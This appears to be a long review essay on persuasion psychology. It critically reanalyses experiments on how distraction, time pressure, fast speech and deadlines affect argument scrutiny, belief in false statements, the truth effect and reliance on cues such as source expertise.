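Mood may influence attitudes more under moderate distraction than under light or heavy distraction. Albarracín and Kumkale (2003), in *Affect as Information in Persuasion*, argue that a mood sways people only if they notice it and fail to dismiss it as irrelevant. Moderate distraction may keep people from dismissing their mood, while heavy distraction may also keep them from noticing it. A side experiment with 80 students compared quiet background noise, a loud conversation, and a very loud conversation with music. Mood shifted attitudes by 0.9 points with the loud conversation and by practically nothing in the other two conditions.

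### Do people judge likelihood before desirability?

The first experiment could not show which of the two judgments comes first, so Albarracín and Wyer's second experiment measured response times. Its 125 students read no message and faced no distraction. On a computer, they rated the likelihood and desirability of the 16 outcomes from the newsletters, some rating likelihood first and others desirability first.

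Albarracín and Wyer reasoned that if people normally judge likelihood before desirability, having already rated likelihood should save them time when they rate desirability. Rating likelihood first cut the average time for a desirability rating from 1.15 seconds to 0.73, while rating desirability first cut the time for a likelihood rating only from 0.99 seconds to 0.89. Albarracín and Wyer took the larger saving as evidence that people judge likelihood first. They report the difference as significant at the .01 level, but their F ratio of 4.52 corresponds to about .04.

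If, as they argue, people can't judge desirability without first judging likelihood, then students who rated desirability first had already judged likelihood and should have answered the likelihood question almost at once. But they took nearly as long as students who rated likelihood first. Perhaps thinking about whether something will happen just brings it to mind vividly enough to make it easier to evaluate.

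The times are puzzling because one of the statements is twenty words long, and most people can't read that much in a second. Either the timing left out part of the reading or students answered before they had finished. The order of the first two steps is best treated as a reasonable guess. The claim about combining doesn't depend on that order, since a reader needs both judgments before combining them.

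### Ten minutes instead of five

If distraction only slows the combining, more time should allow people to finish it. Albarracín and Wyer's third experiment repeated the first with 164 students and a limit of ten minutes. These are the effects on attitudes in the two experiments:

| Effect on attitudes | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Argument quality, undistracted | 2.61 | 1.05 |
| Argument quality, distracted | 0.62 | 1.10 |
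| Good mood versus bad, undistracted | −0.73 | −0.28 |
| Good mood versus bad, distracted | 1.79 | 1.16 |

With ten minutes, distraction no longer narrowed the argument-quality gap, mostly because the gap shrank among undistracted students. The difference between the undistracted and distracted gaps fell from 1.99 points to −0.05, a change of 2.04. Undistracted students' weaker response to argument quality accounts for 1.56 of that, about three quarters, and distracted students' stronger response accounts for 0.48. Albarracín and Wyer concluded that the extra time had eliminated distraction's effect, but if it had fully restored scrutiny, the distracted gap should have risen toward 2.61, the undistracted gap without the extra time.

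The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.75 for each gap's change from one experiment to the other. The distracted students' gain of 0.48 could easily be due to chance. The undistracted students' loss of 1.56 is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is stronger.

Albarracín and Wyer suggest that the loss occurred because undistracted readers, given more time, drew more on what they already knew and relied less on the newsletter. The path models are consistent with this. The explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for the usual measure of scrutiny. If people who think longer respond less to the difference between two messages, a small gap in their responses can reflect a great deal of thinking. The equal gaps at ten minutes therefore can't show that distracted and undistracted readers were thinking equally well.

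The evidence for recovery also depends on the measure. In the ten-minute experiment, the gap between strong and weak arguments in students' intentions to vote for the exam was 3.16 without distraction and 2.05 with it. For actual votes, the gap was 46 percentage points without distraction and 26 with it. Neither reduction was significant, but the vote gap shrank more than it had with five minutes. Even for attitudes, the estimate is imprecise enough that distraction could have narrowed the gap by more than a point.

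Albarracín and Wyer write in the abstract that extra time decreased the influence of mood, but in the results they write that the effects of mood "were not altered," and later that distracted readers went on using their mood even when they could use the arguments. The version in the results is safer, because the drop in mood's effect from 1.79 to 1.16 is smaller than its standard error, and mood still had significantly more effect on distracted students than on undistracted ones. Extra time therefore didn't reliably stop distracted readers from relying on an irrelevant mood, whether or not it helped them use the arguments.

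### Was it the time?

The five-minute and ten-minute limits were used in separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The first two experiments came from Albarracín's 1997 dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Processing of Behavior-Related Communications as a Function of Cognitive Elaboration*, and the third came later. Women made up 54% of the students in the first experiment and 73% in the third. These differences may not matter much, but any difference between the groups could have changed how they responded to the newsletter.

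The time limit may not have affected how long people read. Albarracín and Kumkale used newsletters from the same set as the 2001 experiments, with the same distracting conversation and the same rule that students read only once. They allowed up to ten minutes, and most students finished in three. If students in the 2001 experiments read at that pace, five minutes was enough. Those with ten may have had several spare minutes to think, or they may have put the newsletter down and waited. The loud conversation was meant to last for the whole reading period, so any extra thinking time was probably noisy too.

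Albarracín and Kumkale's first experiment, with 162 students, also provides a comparison for the surprising 2.61. Its undistracted students showed gaps of 1.3 when the exam would apply to them and 1.4 when it would apply only to future students, both much closer to the 1.05 from the ten-minute experiment. The five-minute result may have been unusually large by chance. If so, the drop to 1.05 needs no explanation in terms of time, and distraction did less damage than the fall from 2.61 to 0.62 suggests.

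Among their distracted students, the gap was 1.2 when the exam would apply to them and 0.4 when it would not. Everyone had the same time limit, so perhaps caring about the topic can make up for noise, as Albarracín and Wyer thought time could. However, the overall test for this pattern was not significant, and the groups were again small.

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies both distraction and reading time and measures the response to strong and weak arguments. *Differential impact of affective and cognitive attributes on preference under deliberation and distraction* compares apartment choices people made immediately, after deliberating, or after a distraction. Emotionally appealing features counted for more after distraction than after deliberation. But choosing an apartment from a list of features doesn't require judging an argument. And because distraction replaced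 deliberation, the comparison can't show whether distracted people would benefit from more time.

A proper test would randomly assign students to a short or long time limit, with or without distraction, and record how long each student actually read. It would also need to compare extra time during the noise with quiet time afterward, since a reader who can't combine judgments during a loud conversation might do so easily once it stops. Without that second comparison, the test would need roughly 570 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference if extra time completely removed a distraction effect as large as the one in Albarracín and Wyer's first experiment. If the true effect is half as large, it would need about four times as many.

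## What do time limits do to the weighing of arguments?

Limiting people's time is a simpler way to reduce their processing capacity than playing a loud conversation beside them. Experimenters have limited time in at least four ways, and researchers often call all of them time pressure. But some of these methods keep people from reading the arguments, while others leave time to read but little time to think of objections.

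### Four ways to hurry someone

| What the experimenter does | What it mainly takes away | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits exposure to the message | Reading | Think afterward about whatever they took in |
| Speeds up speech | The pauses in which listeners object | Hear every argument, once |
| Sets a deadline for the answer | Time to object and reconsider | Read everything, if the deadline allows it |
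| Makes people aware of a clock | Calm | Read and object, as far as worry lets them |

Time limits can lead people to accept a bad conclusion by cutting short either their reading or their thinking. A student who gets twenty seconds with a page of text may never reach the flaw in its fourth argument, and needs more time to read. If the student reads the whole page but has to answer at once, they may see the flaw without working out why it matters. In that case they need more time to think before answering.

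In practice the four overlap. Announcing a short limit makes readers less calm as well as giving them less time to read. Listeners to fast speech may not feel hurried at all, but they may form a different impression of the speaker. Awareness of a clock is the hardest to study by itself. An experimenter could give everyone ample time and show a countdown to only half of them, but none of the experiments below did this.

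### Faster speech

Advertisers can save money by speeding up speech, because shorter commercials cost less to air. In a series of experiments, Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran (1986), in *Time compression, response opportunity, and persuasion*, found that compressed advertisements captured less attention and drew fewer thoughts about their claims. Compression also reduced the effect of message quality on attitudes toward the brand and increased the effect of source credibility. Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts all of these results, including the stronger form of its prediction about cues.

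In *The Effects of Time Compressed Advertising on Brand Attitude Judgments*, Hausknecht and Moore (1986) repeated this work after correcting possible faults in the design. Compression again interfered with processing of the message, but this time people did not pay more attention to cues. Researchers have little to gain from failing to replicate their own result, so the failure deserves some weight.

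Smith and Shaffer carried out the other early experiments. Two popular summaries, PsyBlog's *Talking Fast May Be A Sign Of Intelligence And Has Other Advantages* (2022) and *How To Speak Persuasively*, describe one from 1991. Students heard slow, intermediate or fast speech for or against keeping the legal drinking age at 21. Fast speech was the most persuasive when students disliked the position and the least persuasive when they liked it. This is consistent with fast speech disrupting listeners' thoughts but, like the earliest distraction experiments, does not show whether listeners got worse at telling good arguments from bad.

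In 1995, Smith and Shaffer presented listeners with strong and weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute. The faster speech reduced the difference in agreement between strong and weak arguments, whether the topic was moderately or highly relevant to the listeners. It also made the message more persuasive, but only when the topic was moderately relevant, perhaps because listeners treated the fast delivery itself as a reason to agree.

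A 600-word message takes 200 seconds at 180 words a minute and about 164 seconds at 220, so the faster speed cut listeners' time by less than a fifth. If such a small loss weakens scrutiny, it may be mainly because listeners can't stop the speaker to think, or go back.

In the largest and most recent of these tests, *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier researchers had compared too few speeds. They expected the argument-quality gap to be narrow for very slow speech, which is boring and tiring to follow, wider at a moderate pace, and narrow again when speech became too fast. They edited recordings of one woman to change her speed but not her pitch, which avoids a common problem with compressed tape. She described a plan to reduce tuition for students who work part-time for their university, and gave either strong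 or weak arguments for it.

Their first experiment had 332 students in Canada. The second was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded the design and analysis in advance, and kept 307 students in Spain after exclusions. The published regression coefficients imply roughly the following gaps on a seven-point scale, if the groups were equal in size:

| Words per minute | Gap, Canadian students | Gap, Spanish students |
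|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 148 | 2.0 | not tested |
| 174 (natural pace) | not tested | 1.9 |
| 192 | 1.5 | not tested |
| 197 | 1.3 | not tested |
| 202 | not tested | 0.9 |

The Canadian results have the predicted shape, with an oddity at the fast end. The two fastest recordings differ by only five words a minute, under 3%, yet listeners rated the speaker's confidence at 5.89 on the slower one and 5.39 on the faster. Listeners are unlikely to have noticed so small a change in speed, so the drop may be due to chance or to some other difference between the two recordings.

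Among the Spanish students, the rise between 113 and 174 words a minute was well within chance, and only the fall between 174 and 202 was significant. Guyer and colleagues had preregistered a linear effect, so the preregistration doesn't support a curve. They had expected that faster speech would not consistently impair processing until it was about 25% above the natural pace, but the impairment appeared at about 15%. They also changed the planned analysis from analysis of variance to regression, though the original method gave a significant result too (p = .044).

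Guyer and colleagues then pooled these experiments with four others, for a total of 3,958 participants, to avoid selective reporting. They found no sign that faster speech steadily widened or narrowed the gap. The gap did follow a curve (p = .031), but a much shallower one, with a coefficient of −2.56, compared with −17.40 in Canada and −13.95 in Spain. The average gap was about one point, and a curve this shallow reduces it by only a few tenths of a point at the slowest and fastest speeds.

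Without the Canadian and Spanish experiments, which were the two most favorable, the coefficient would be about −1.5 with a standard error of about 1.2, estimated roughly from the published standard errors. The other four experiments, with more than 3,300 people, therefore provide little evidence of a curve on their own. A second measure gave stronger evidence, since the thoughts people listed predicted their attitudes less well at very slow and very fast speeds (p = .001). This also suggests less thinking at those speeds, although one alternative test for a curve gave partly different results on this measure.

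The pooled data also suggest why fast speech might matter. Listeners who felt able to follow the message showed a gap of 1.15 points, compared with 0.80 for those who felt less able. The curve disappeared once the analysis accounted for this feeling. The speaker's apparent confidence did not explain the curve in the same way. This supports an explanation based on capacity, but listeners reported their ability after hearing the message, so their opinion of the arguments may have influenced their reports.

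### Twenty seconds with a page of text

Limiting reading time avoids a problem with fast speech, which also changes how the speaker sounds. Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, gave 118 business students either five minutes or twenty seconds to read a testimonial of nearly 600 words about a computer scanner. Reading it all in twenty seconds would have required about 1,750 words a minute, so students with that limit could only skim. The experimenters warned them that they would have very little time, so that they wouldn't start slowly and get through only a few sentences.

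In the strong version, the scanner took 5 to 10 seconds per document, cost less than $200 and came with a five-year warranty. In the weak version it took 5 to 10 *minutes*, cost $300 and had a thirty-day warranty. Sparks and Areni also varied the speaker's style. Half the students read a fluent testimonial, and half read one full of "um," "I guess" and "you know." Averaging their published means gives these results:

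| Measure | Five minutes | Twenty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the arguments answered correctly, out of five | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Thoughts about the arguments | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Strong–weak gap in net favorable thoughts | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Strong–weak gap in attitudes (seven-point scale) | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Advantage of the fluent style in attitudes | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Cutting reading time by 93% removed nearly two thirds of the gap in thoughts but little more than a third of the gap in attitudes. Sparks and Areni do not report whether the change in the attitude gap was significant. Their means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.4 for a change of about 0.6, so the change could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the study could have detected only a loss of about half the original attitude gap or more. The change in the thought gap was more than three times its standard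 error.

The skimmers answered about one question in five correctly, so it is surprising that any gap in attitudes survived. The materials probably explain it, because the quality of the arguments lay in single facts that readers could catch at a glance. Anyone who sees the words "5 to 10 minutes" knows that the scanner is bad, and the skimmers did tend to get the questions about the first two arguments right. If the weak version had contained a confounded comparison instead, skimmers would have missed the flaw.

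The skimmers were not more influenced by the speaker's style either. Its effect was somewhat smaller at twenty seconds, but not significantly so. As in the repeat of the compressed-advertisement experiments, reduced processing did not measurably increase reliance on the cue.

These numbers look strange beside the Spanish speech experiment, where speeding the voice from 174 to 202 words a minute cut the time by 14% and the gap by about half. So the number of seconds lost poorly predicts the harm. Skimmers can look for the price and the warranty, whereas listeners have to hear every sentence in order. The pooled analysis suggests that the Spanish estimate may also be too large.

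Only four of the projects covered here tested the claim about scrutiny directly, by varying both argument quality and time: the compressed-advertisement experiments and their replication, Smith and Shaffer's 1995 experiment, the scanner experiment, and the six experiments by Guyer and colleagues. Albarracín and Wyer's work is not among them because its five-minute and ten-minute limits were used in separate experiments. The results of all four projects suggest that people respond less to argument quality when the pace is high. But three of them changed the speed of speech, and the one that limited reading time did not produce a reliable change in attitudes.

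### A deadline for the answer

None of the four set a deadline for the judgment itself. The classic research on deadlines is instead about when people stop considering alternatives. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, called this "epistemic freezing." Someone who freezes has reached a judgment and becomes less aware of plausible alternatives or conflicting evidence. Kruglanski and Freund expected people to freeze more under time pressure and less when they feared that others would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong.

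Their three experiments, with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers, tested for three forms of freezing. In a primacy effect, early information about a person counts for more than later information. In ethnic stereotyping, people judge someone by what they believe about that person's group. In anchoring, a numerical estimate stays too close to the number the person started from. All three should grow under time pressure, most of all among people who fear evaluation. That last prediction makes sense if people who don't fear a mistake freeze early anyway, so a deadline does little to reduce how carefully they think.

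*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) reports that three further experiments strongly confirmed the 1983 findings. Only one used time pressure. The other two made people want a definite answer by other means, and primacy effects still changed as predicted. A deadline may therefore affect people partly by making them want to be finished, as well as by limiting their time. Extra time would not necessarily help such people, because they might settle on an answer early and stop.

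A hurried reader who freezes after the first argument should still respond to that argument's quality, so these experiments don't show that hurried people can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The standard strong and weak messages are each of one quality throughout, so a judgment based on the opening will agree with one based on the whole. A reader could therefore show a normal argument-quality gap after ignoring most of the text. The effect of freezing would appear only in a mixed message, such as one that opens with two good reasons and then makes a serious error. Experiments on true-or-false statements also use deadlines, but they test whether people believe single claims, not how they weigh a case.

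### Can a little pressure help?

Many people say they work better with a deadline. Suri and Monroe (2003) allowed for this in *The Effects of Time Constraints on Consumers' Judgments of Prices and Products*, proposing that a time limit affects both people's motivation to process information and their resources for doing so. They studied how shoppers use price, which can signal quality as well as what the buyer gives up. Judging quality by price is a shortcut, much like trusting an expert. Because they varied price and not the strength of arguments, their work tests only indirectly whether the account applies to weighing arguments.

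An invented example shows what the account implies if mild pressure makes people try harder. Suppose that people do as much thinking as they want to or as much as they can, whichever is less:

| Time limit | Thinking possible | Casual reader wants | Casual reader does | Keen reader wants | Keen reader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Mild | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Severe | 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

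The mild limit doubles the casual reader's thinking because it makes an idle task seem worth some effort and still leaves time for that effort. The keen reader was already trying hard, so any limit that has an effect can only reduce their thinking. On this reasoning, mild pressure should increase scrutiny only among people who would otherwise not have bothered, and severe pressure should reduce it for everyone.

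Testing this takes at least three levels of pressure, which Kao (2011), in *Message sidedness in advertising*, had. The 336 undergraduates saw advertisements under low, moderate or high time pressure. Some advertisements were one-sided, giving only the product's merits, and others were two-sided, admitting drawbacks as well. Kao also compared students high and low in need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking:

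| Time pressure | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two-sided more persuasive | One-sided more persuasive |
| Moderate | Two-sided more persuasive | Two-sided more persuasive |
| High | No difference | One-sided more persuasive |

Students who enjoy thinking lost their preference for two-sided advertisements under high time pressure, and students who don't enjoy it showed the preference only under moderate pressure. If that preference is a sign of thinking, these results are close to what the example predicts.

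But preferring a two-sided message doesn't necessarily show scrutiny. People may prefer it because they weighed its content, or because admitting a drawback makes the advertiser look honest, which is a cue. Kao didn't vary the quality of the arguments, so the results can't separate these explanations. Moderate pressure also made people like the advertisements more overall than low or high pressure did, and greater overall liking isn't evidence of scrutiny. The 336 students were also divided by pressure, message and need for cognition, which leaves about 28 per group if the split was even. That is few for a pattern in which the preferred message switches twice.

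Guyer and colleagues used both strong and weak arguments, but their two experiments don't suggest that hurrying people beyond an ordinary pace makes them more careful. The rising half of the curve they report begins at 113 words a minute, about two thirds of the speaker's natural pace, so speeding her up from there relieves boredom and puts little pressure on listeners. In the experiment that included her natural pace, the gap between strong and weak arguments was widest at that pace and narrower when she spoke faster.

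The data on motivation go against the account. In the pooled analysis, listeners who reported more motivation to process the message showed a smaller argument-quality gap (0.83 points) than those who reported less (1.12 points). However, the questions probably measured something other than motivation, since one of them asked how far the speaker seemed like someone worth listening to. Listeners who liked the speaker may have rated her highly on that question and also been generous to her weak arguments.

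## Are claims accepted by default when checking is cut short?

People who run out of time to check a claim may make mistakes in both directions, rejecting some true claims and accepting some false ones, or they may mostly accept false ones. The difference matters to anyone who combines many people's judgments, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, while a shared bias toward answering "true" remains no matter how many judges are added.

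Random error lowers discrimination (d'), while a tendency to answer "true" lowers c, the index of response bias. The experiments below can separate these effects because each item was either true or false.

### Believing first, checking later

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, proposed that people lean toward acceptance because of how they understand language. They contrasted Descartes's view of belief with that of Spinoza, another seventeenth-century philosopher. Descartes thought that a person can understand an idea without judging it, then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step.

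Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. One librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. Another tags only the novels, which saves a lot of work if most of the books are nonfiction. But in the second library, a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads and tags it.

Both systems sort the books correctly given enough time, but they differ when something interrupts the sorting. If Spinoza is right, interrupted people should mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse. If Descartes is right, there is no reason to expect interruption to affect one kind of claim more than the other.

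In the first experiment, 35 students learned what they thought was Hopi vocabulary from statements like "A twyrin is a doctor." The words were nonsense, so the students could not rely on prior knowledge. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and on most trials the word "true" or "false" followed a few seconds later. Sometimes a tone sounded just after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they classified each statement as true, false, one they had no information about, or one they had never seen.

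The second experiment used smiling men instead of statements. The experimenters told 20 women which men were really happy and which were faking, and sometimes interrupted the women with a tone that they had to identify as high or low. In the third experiment, 30 students memorized facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged sentences about it, some of which they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier without judging them.

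The published percentages allow a rough calculation of d' and c, counting every answer other than "true" as a rejection:

| Experiment | Condition | True items called true | False items called true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopi words | Uninterrupted | 55% | 21% | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Hopi words | Interrupted | 58% | 33% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Smiling faces | Uninterrupted | 60% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.07 |
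| Smiling faces | Interrupted | 65% | 65% | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Glarks | Not read beforehand | 92% | 17% | 2.34 | −0.21 |
| Glarks | Speed-read beforehand | 96% | 25% | 2.43 | −0.52 |

In the first two experiments, interruption barely affected accuracy on true items but made people much worse on false ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. However, people who had lost track of the labels and guessed "true" would produce the same pattern. Losing track of the labels lowers accuracy on both kinds of item. Guessing "true" lowers it further on false items but raises it on true ones, which can cancel out the loss.

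The faces look very much like a case of this. Interrupted women called 65% of the real smiles real, and did the same for 65% of the fake ones. They apparently remembered nothing the experimenters had told them, and "happy" is a natural guess about a smiling man. Telling them that a smile was fake before they saw it didn't help. Gilbert and colleagues took this to mean that people can't choose to start out skeptical, but women who had forgotten the label would also have gained nothing from hearing it early.

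Gilbert and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and tested it with the Hopi data. Students mistook 8% of statements they had never seen for false ones and only 3% for true ones, so they had no general habit of guessing "true." They also took no longer to answer about interrupted statements, though they might have been slower if they were unsure. These are reasonable checks, but the unseen statements show only how people guess about something they don't recognize. Students who remember a statement but forget whether it was labeled true or false may guess differently.

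The students in the Hopi experiment could say that they had no information. Interruption cut their correct answers on false statements from 55% to 35%, but their "true" answers rose by only 12 percentage points, which fell just short of significance. The women judging faces had no such option, and when their correct answers fell by 30 points, their "true" answers rose by the same amount. Some of the apparent belief may therefore come from making undecided people choose. The samples were also small, and each student in the Hopi experiment saw only two interrupted false statements.

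The effect in the glark experiment was almost entirely a shift in bias. Students who had speed-read a sentence were more likely to call it true whether or not it was, but they could still tell true from false as well as before. They may have believed the sentence as part of understanding it, or it may have felt familiar. Gilbert and colleagues point out that students who had already *judged* a false sentence did better on it the second time, so exposure alone can't explain the effect. But those students could also remember their earlier answer, which may have outweighed the familiarity.

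### False statements in a crime report

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, next tested whether the effect would carry over to decisions. They gave people reports about a criminal defendant and asked them to recommend a prison sentence. The color of the text marked some statements as false. In some reports the false statements made the crime seem worse, and in others they excused it. Some readers also had to watch for the number 5 among digits moving across the screen.

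In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, reports the prison sentences that readers recommended. Readers without the digit task recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 when they excused it. Readers with the task recommended 5.83 years after false excuses and nearly twice as long after false aggravating details. The digit task therefore added about four years when the false details were aggravating, but took off only 0.2 years when they were excuses. Nearly all of the effect came from the aggravating details, possibly because the excuses were weaker.

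A third experiment used time pressure instead of the digit task, and participants read about a college student instead of a defendant. Hurried readers believed more of the false information, and it affected how much they liked the student. This is the most direct evidence from Gilbert's group that time pressure has the same effect as a second task.

In all of these experiments, someone else had already decided what was true, and readers only had to register and remember a label. The interruption interfered with that. Someone checking a proof or a news story has no such label and must first find the error. So people who remember labels poorly under pressure aren't necessarily bad at finding errors.

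### What people know and what the falsehood tells them

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that the Hopi statements were a special case. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, so you can only remember the original statement with "false" attached to it. But if you learn that someone does not own a television, you know something about that person and can remember that instead.

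In one experiment, 20 students saw a series of faces, each with a statement labeled true or false of the person. Sometimes a tone interrupted them, and they had to identify it. When knowing that a statement was false revealed little about the person ("this person drinks tea for breakfast"), interruption made students misremember false statements as true, as Gilbert had found. When knowing it was false was informative, interruption had no such effect. The difference was statistically clear (p = .005) despite the small sample.

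In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognized related words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds when the statement had been labeled true, 721 when it had been labeled false, and 698 when the label had not yet appeared. If people believed statements by default, they should have responded as quickly after unlabeled statements as after those labeled true. They were slower, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of Gilbert's proposal.

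If people remember an informative falsehood by what it implies, though, learning that someone does *not* expect things to turn out well should make "pessimist" easier to recognize. Hasson and colleagues found that it did not. They suggest that people form only a general impression of the person at first, so it remains unclear why informative falsehoods survive interruption.

Background knowledge may also protect people. In *You don't have to believe everything you read* (2008), Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann repeated the Hopi procedure with ordinary facts. Their 36 students knew a lot about some topics ("Soft soap is edible") and little about others ("Tooth paste contains sulfur"). When a tone sounded during the label, accuracy on falsehoods about unfamiliar topics fell from 55% to 45%. Accuracy on those about familiar topics fell from 83% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

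They concluded that people with relevant knowledge can reject false claims quickly and with little effort. That may be too strong. The same effect produces a smaller change in percentage points near the top of the scale. In the z units used for d', the drop was about 0.15 for familiar falsehoods and 0.25 for obscure ones, so knowledge may have reduced the drop without preventing it.

Their later experiments are better evidence that some checking is automatic. Students judged the spelling of words that made up short sentences. When a sentence was false, they had more trouble answering "yes" to the spelling question, although the sentence's truth had nothing to do with the task. It is hard to see why this would happen unless they had noticed that the sentence was false.

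*Plausibility matters*, a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment, added plainly implausible statements. The lean toward "true" did not extend to them, and if anything, interrupted people seemed to take them as false from the start. So people who can't finish checking a claim may judge it by how likely it sounds rather than accept it by default. They would then accept plausible falsehoods and reject implausible truths. This would be a problem for anyone screening for plausible errors, including evaluators who accept wrong AI answers under time limits.

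None of these replies had people look for errors in a text while reading at different speeds. *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* comes closer. Its participants read text containing details that conflicted with what they remembered, and those told to read slowly noticed more of the conflicts than those told to read quickly. In another experiment, slow readers were more resistant to misleading details. But in experiments with stories that contain factual errors, presenting the text more slowly has not stopped readers from absorbing the errors.

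### Do deadlines make repeated statements more believable?

People are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, which psychologists call the truth effect. In three experiments reported in *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that a deadline did not strengthen this effect, although they had expected it to. A common explanation for the effect is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If judging by ease is quick and searching memory for relevant facts is slow, the effect should be stronger under a deadline.

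In the first study, 70 students judged trivia such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal." Half had 650 milliseconds to answer once the options appeared, and the rest had no time limit. Students called 61% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones. The deadline had almost no effect on that gap and did not make students more likely to say "true" overall. But the trivia were so obscure that students called false statements true more often than true ones, so they had no real ability to tell them apart that the deadline could impair.

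The second experiment added easy statements and played everything through headphones, so that hurried students couldn't save time by reading faster. Half of the 149 students had one second to answer. The others had to wait at least a second and were told to think carefully. Repetition again raised belief by about the same amount in both groups. This time, hurried students said "true" slightly more often (56% of the time against 52%), though the other group's instructions to think carefully may account for some of the difference. The hurried students were not reliably worse at telling true statements from false ones.

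A statement took about four seconds to play, and hurried students answered an average of 0.4 seconds after it ended. Many had probably made up their minds while listening, in which case the deadline took away little thinking. To try to prevent this, the third experiment paraphrased the repeated statements and mixed in others that contradicted what students had read. It also gave each hurried student a deadline shorter than 80% of their own unhurried response times. The truth effect still didn't grow.

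Nadarevic and colleagues now favor a theory with no slow process for the deadline to cut off. In this theory, a statement seems true if it activates many ideas in memory that fit together, and both repetition and knowledge strengthen the connections between those ideas. Earlier work that they review provides only weak evidence against this theory. In an experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, repetition raised belief by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale among motivated, undistracted people and by 1.4 points among unmotivated, distracted people.

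### News headlines

Readers can reason more about a news headline than about a trivia claim, because they can ask whether the event is likely, who would have reported it and what else would have to be true. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had 1,635 people judge each headline twice, first under a deadline while holding something in memory and then with no constraints. People believed false headlines more in their first answers than in their second, but believed true headlines about equally in both. A comparison group that answered once, without constraints, also believed fewer false headlines than the first group did in its constrained answers.

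When belief changes only for false headlines, discrimination and bias both change. Suppose people accept 60% of true headlines throughout, and reflection lowers their acceptance of false ones from 40% to 30%. Then d' rises from 0.51 to 0.78, meaning they are better at telling true from false, and c rises from 0 to 0.14, meaning they are more skeptical. Gilbert's proposal would predict this pattern, but the memory task and the deadline were imposed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made people credulous.

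*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump, Geers and colleagues, 2022) reports a study that used time pressure alone and measured discrimination and bias separately. Hurried people got worse at telling true headlines from false ones but no readier to say "true." They accepted more false headlines, as they would if belief were the default, but they also rejected more true ones, which a default of belief would not predict. Whether a headline was familiar or suited their politics still influenced their judgments.

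## Do people rely more on cues when capacity falls?

People who are short of time or attention can get worse at judging arguments without relying more on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Accounts of distraction often merge the claim that arguments lose influence when capacity falls with the claim that cues gain influence. To test both claims, an experimenter has to vary the arguments and the cue in the same experiment and measure the effect of each.

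### Two claims that can come apart

Suppose people hear a strong or weak message from an expert or a novice and rate their agreement from 1 to 9. These invented means show one result at full capacity and three possible results under distraction:

| | Expert, strong | Expert, weak | Novice, strong | Novice, weak | Argument-quality gap | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
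| Distracted, cue unchanged | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Distracted, cue gains | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Distracted, cue loses too | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The arguments lose the same amount of influence in every row with distraction, but people rely more on the speaker's expertise in only one of those rows.

In the case where an expert speaker adds exactly one point of agreement with or without distraction, expertise accounts for 10% of the variation among the four means at full capacity and 50% under distraction. A researcher who reported only these percentages would seem to have found that distracted people rely more on the speaker's credentials, even though the effect of expertise is the same size in both conditions.

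A cue could gain influence when capacity falls if careful reading normally suppresses it. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, recount several ways Petty (1994) proposed this suppression might happen. Careful readers may pay less attention to the cue, the arguments may outweigh it, or readers may notice it and decide that it's irrelevant. In each case, distraction could restore the cue's influence by interfering with careful reading. If readers just add the cue's effect to that of the arguments, careful reading doesn't suppress the cue, so distraction has no lost influence to restore.

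Experiments on distraction and speed have had mixed results. Distraction made an irrelevant mood more influential. Speeding up advertisements did the same for source credibility in earlier work, but Hausknecht and Moore found no such increase when they repeated it. In the scanner experiment, the speaker's style had, if anything, less effect on people who could only skim.

### When people can't follow the message

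Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, found a clearer case of a cue gaining influence. People read about a new product that either an expert or a novice had supposedly invented. One study varied how long they saw the information, and the other varied how much background knowledge they had for understanding it. The inventor's expertise influenced the attitudes only of people who understood little.

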